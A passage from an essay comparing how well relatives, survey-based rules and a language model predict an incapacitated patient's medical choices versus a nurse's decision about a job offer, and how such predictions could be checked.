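The survey-based rule did as well as relatives because one feature of the situation, whether the patient would be able to think and communicate again, determines what most people choose. Few job offers have such a feature. If nurses were evenly divided over the distant hospital's offer, a rule that predicted the same choice for all of them would be right only half the time. Researchers can still describe the same job to thousands of nurses, as they can with a coma, but they can't do this with a marriage because much depends on the particular person each nurse would marry.

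The relatives' results also suggest that knowing someone well is not enough to predict a choice they have seldom discussed. The nurse has heard her father talk for decades, but he may never have mentioned ventilators. Her letters about the hospital's job offer directly address that decision, so they could reveal more about it than a much larger collection of messages on other subjects. The Swiss models relied heavily on age and sex, which may not help much in predicting whether she would take one nursing job over another.

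The nurse can also speak for herself. When a patient can't, and relatives correctly predict the patient's choice about 68% of the time, a model that is right 70% of the time may be worth consulting. The same accuracy wouldn't justify overruling the nurse about her own career. She can reject a bad suggestion, explain what it missed, and change her mind later, though she usually gives something up by doing so.

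Predictions about careers are also easier to check. Researchers could ask relatives and a language model to predict which job offers a group of nurses will accept, then see what the nurses do. They could then ask the nurses about any wrong predictions, which they can't do with patients who never regain the ability to speak.
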